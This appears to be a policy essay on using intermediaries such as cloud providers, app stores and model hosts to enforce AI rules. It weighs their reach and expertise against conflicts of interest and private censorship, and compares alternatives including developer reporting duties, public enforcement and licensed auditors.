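A cloud provider might not know what a customer is using its chips for. The customer could be training a model, running one for its own users or simulating the weather, and providers promise to keep customers' data confidential. Patterns of electricity use and network traffic would help to distinguish these activities, but a customer could disguise those patterns to hide a training run.

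A customer could also avoid being reported by training the model for 29 days with each of five companies in turn. Each company would see only a fifth of the total and would have nothing to report. The regulator could catch this by collecting reports at a lower threshold and combining them, but it would then receive many more reports about harmless projects.

Identity checks can also be evaded. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and cloud companies could copy many of their methods, but a foreign buyer can set up an American company to sign the contract. A developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud company.

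The biggest cloud companies also have a conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI as well as computing power, and all three have invested in AI developers that use their clouds. A duty to monitor training runs would give them a reason to look closely at competitors' work. They might also be slow to report a company in which they own a stake. A rule could limit these problems by requiring them to keep monitoring staff separate from the rest of the business and to send reports only to the regulator.

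### The case for delegation

The best argument for using intermediaries is that wrongdoers are often out of reach. In *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, Gangwar (2026) reports that researchers traced a network of disguised apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. An American or European prosecutor could spend years trying to bring them to court. Apple and Google can remove an app in a day, and their stores supply apps to most of the world's smartphones.

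Intermediaries also have technical knowledge that regulators lack. Hugging Face's staff know how people modify models, and a cloud company knows how its chips are normally used. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that requiring firms to inspect the businesses they deal with is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority".

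Intermediaries may also reduce the need for harsher laws. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, suggests that American courts and legislators could regulate the internet lightly because companies that host, carry or index content were able to curb the worst harms. If app stores reliably removed nudification tools, for example, governments would have less reason to restrict image generators in general, but the stores' record so far makes reliable removal hard to count on.

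### The risks of private enforcement

An intermediary with a vague duty has to write the detailed rules itself, and may write them to suit someone else. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make Xi Jinping sing. Staff cited a ban on political use in the licence for one of the model's components. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials had been involved, and Hugging Face later attributed the removal request to the rights holder. In either case, people lost a tool for political satire because of a licence that no legislature had approved. GitHub received a similar complaint from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

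Defenders of delegation can answer that this calls for clearer laws and better appeals. A company can also correct itself, as GitHub did. In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after taking legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest similar complaints. But GitHub reversed its decision after a public outcry, and an unknown developer with a small project could not count on one.

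Conflicts of interest are harder to fix through appeals. In January 2026, the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok led to pressure on Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. Because Google sells a rival chatbot, xAI could have accused it of eliminating a competitor if it removed Grok, and critics could have accused it of applying its rules only to small developers if it did not. A regulator could decide more credibly, which suggests that intermediaries should handle clear cases and refer disputes about major competitors to a public authority.

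Giving intermediaries more duties also gives them more power. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how a few payment firms are changing what people can easily find online, including on the games site Itch.io. A developer rejected by the main card networks has few other ways to take money. Governments could respond by encouraging competition, as the EU has done by making Apple allow other app stores on iPhones. But every new store is another place where a banned app can reappear, and a small store may have few reviewers. More competition therefore protects developers from unfair decisions but weakens enforcement.

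Rules for intermediaries can be useful despite the usual objection that people evade them. Civitai's models are a clear example of evasion, but the ban still made them harder to use. Civitai had made it easy to find a model of a particular person and generate images with it on the same site. Finding an archive, downloading a model and running it on a personal computer takes more skill and determination, so some casual users will give up. The ban would have worked better if Civitai had given Hugging Face digital fingerprints of the banned files, so that Hugging Face could block exact copies as they arrived. This would have reduced part of the problem to finding copies, which is easier, although a small change to a file would defeat an exact fingerprint.

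### What are the alternatives?

Governments can put duties on developers instead. The EU's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of knowing that it will. This avoids much of the guesswork in the cloud proposal, because developers know what they are training and how much computing power they have used, even if they split the work between several cloud companies. A dishonest developer could stay silent, so reports from cloud companies would still be useful as a check. Providing these reports would be a much lighter duty for cloud companies than deciding which models are dangerous.

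Duties on developers work least well for tools that anyone can copy and change. The person who turns an open image model into a nudification tool may be anonymous, and the model's original developer may have had no part in it. Laws such as Minnesota's ban on nudification tools therefore target whoever runs the service, but this helps only if the law can be enforced against the operator.

Direct public enforcement keeps decisions with officials who must follow public law. It is slow and expensive, but it can work without reaching every offender. San Francisco's letters named only 13 apps and led Apple to remove several. Apple also tightened its guidelines in October, three days after Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. This timing suggests that outside investigations by officials or nonprofits can make intermediaries enforce rules they already have. A regulator could run such investigations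 regularly at little cost.

A third possibility is licensed auditors, who could inspect a developer's safety measures or an app store's review process without owning a competing product. Abbott and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which enlists independent bodies to accredit the private auditors who monitor food imports. They also describe how such systems fail. Accredited auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a deadly fire there in 2012, and credit rating agencies made huge profits while misjudging risks before the financial crisis.

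In both cases, companies could choose and pay the inspectors or raters who assessed them. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on the industry and changing them every few years. Auditors would still need a clear standard, which the EU's labelling rules lack. Auditors are therefore better suited to checking whether a company follows a defined procedure than to deciding what makes an AI model safe.

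These alternatives can work alongside intermediaries. For a nudification app, it would be sensible for the law to ban the tool, the store to remove it, and a regulator to test the store and handle serious appeals. A developer would report a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the amount of computing power.

### Harms that leave no visible post

Experience with deepfakes is least useful for AI harms that produce nothing for the public to see. A deepfake is itself evidence, so the person shown can send the platform a link and a moderator can look at the image. A researcher can also upload a test file to see how the platform responds. Removing the post also ends at least some of the harm.

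Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applications, and the system unfairly rejects older people. Each applicant receives an ordinary rejection and cannot compare it with other applicants' results. The cloud company running the system sees only computing activity. An app store could check the developer's documents but not the thousands of decisions made later. The employer and the developer have the records that would reveal the pattern, so a regulator would do better to put duties on them than on the intermediaries.

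Misuse for hacking is difficult to police for a different reason. Gorwa and Veale point out that GitHub hosts Metasploit, a set of hacking tools that security professionals use to find weaknesses in systems they are protecting, and that criminals can use to break in. An AI model that finds software flaws has the same two uses, and its output may look identical in both. The difference is whether the user has permission to test the system, which the model's host usually doesn't know.

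Notice and removal may have no equivalent for these harms, because the victim often discovers the damage without knowing that AI was involved or which company supplied it. Even a correct complaint may come too late. A platform can delete an intimate image and block later copies, but a cloud company that stops renting computers to a hacker cannot return the stolen data. Similarly, the host of a dangerous model cannot take back copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

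Mistakes are also harder to notice than a wrong AI label, which a photographer can see and complain about. If a cloud company wrongly reports a researcher's medical project to the government, the researcher may never find out, and the regulator may never learn that the report was wrong. The rules would need to require these intermediaries to record their reasons for each report and let an independent body review a sample of cases, including projects they decided not to report.

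Intermediaries could still help with the narrower task of keeping records. A cloud company can record who rented how many chips, and a model host can record who uploaded a file and when. Intermediaries already have this information, so they can supply it reliably without having to judge what a customer intends. Investigators could use it after an incident, though it would help a regulator much less than a platform does by removing a deepfake.
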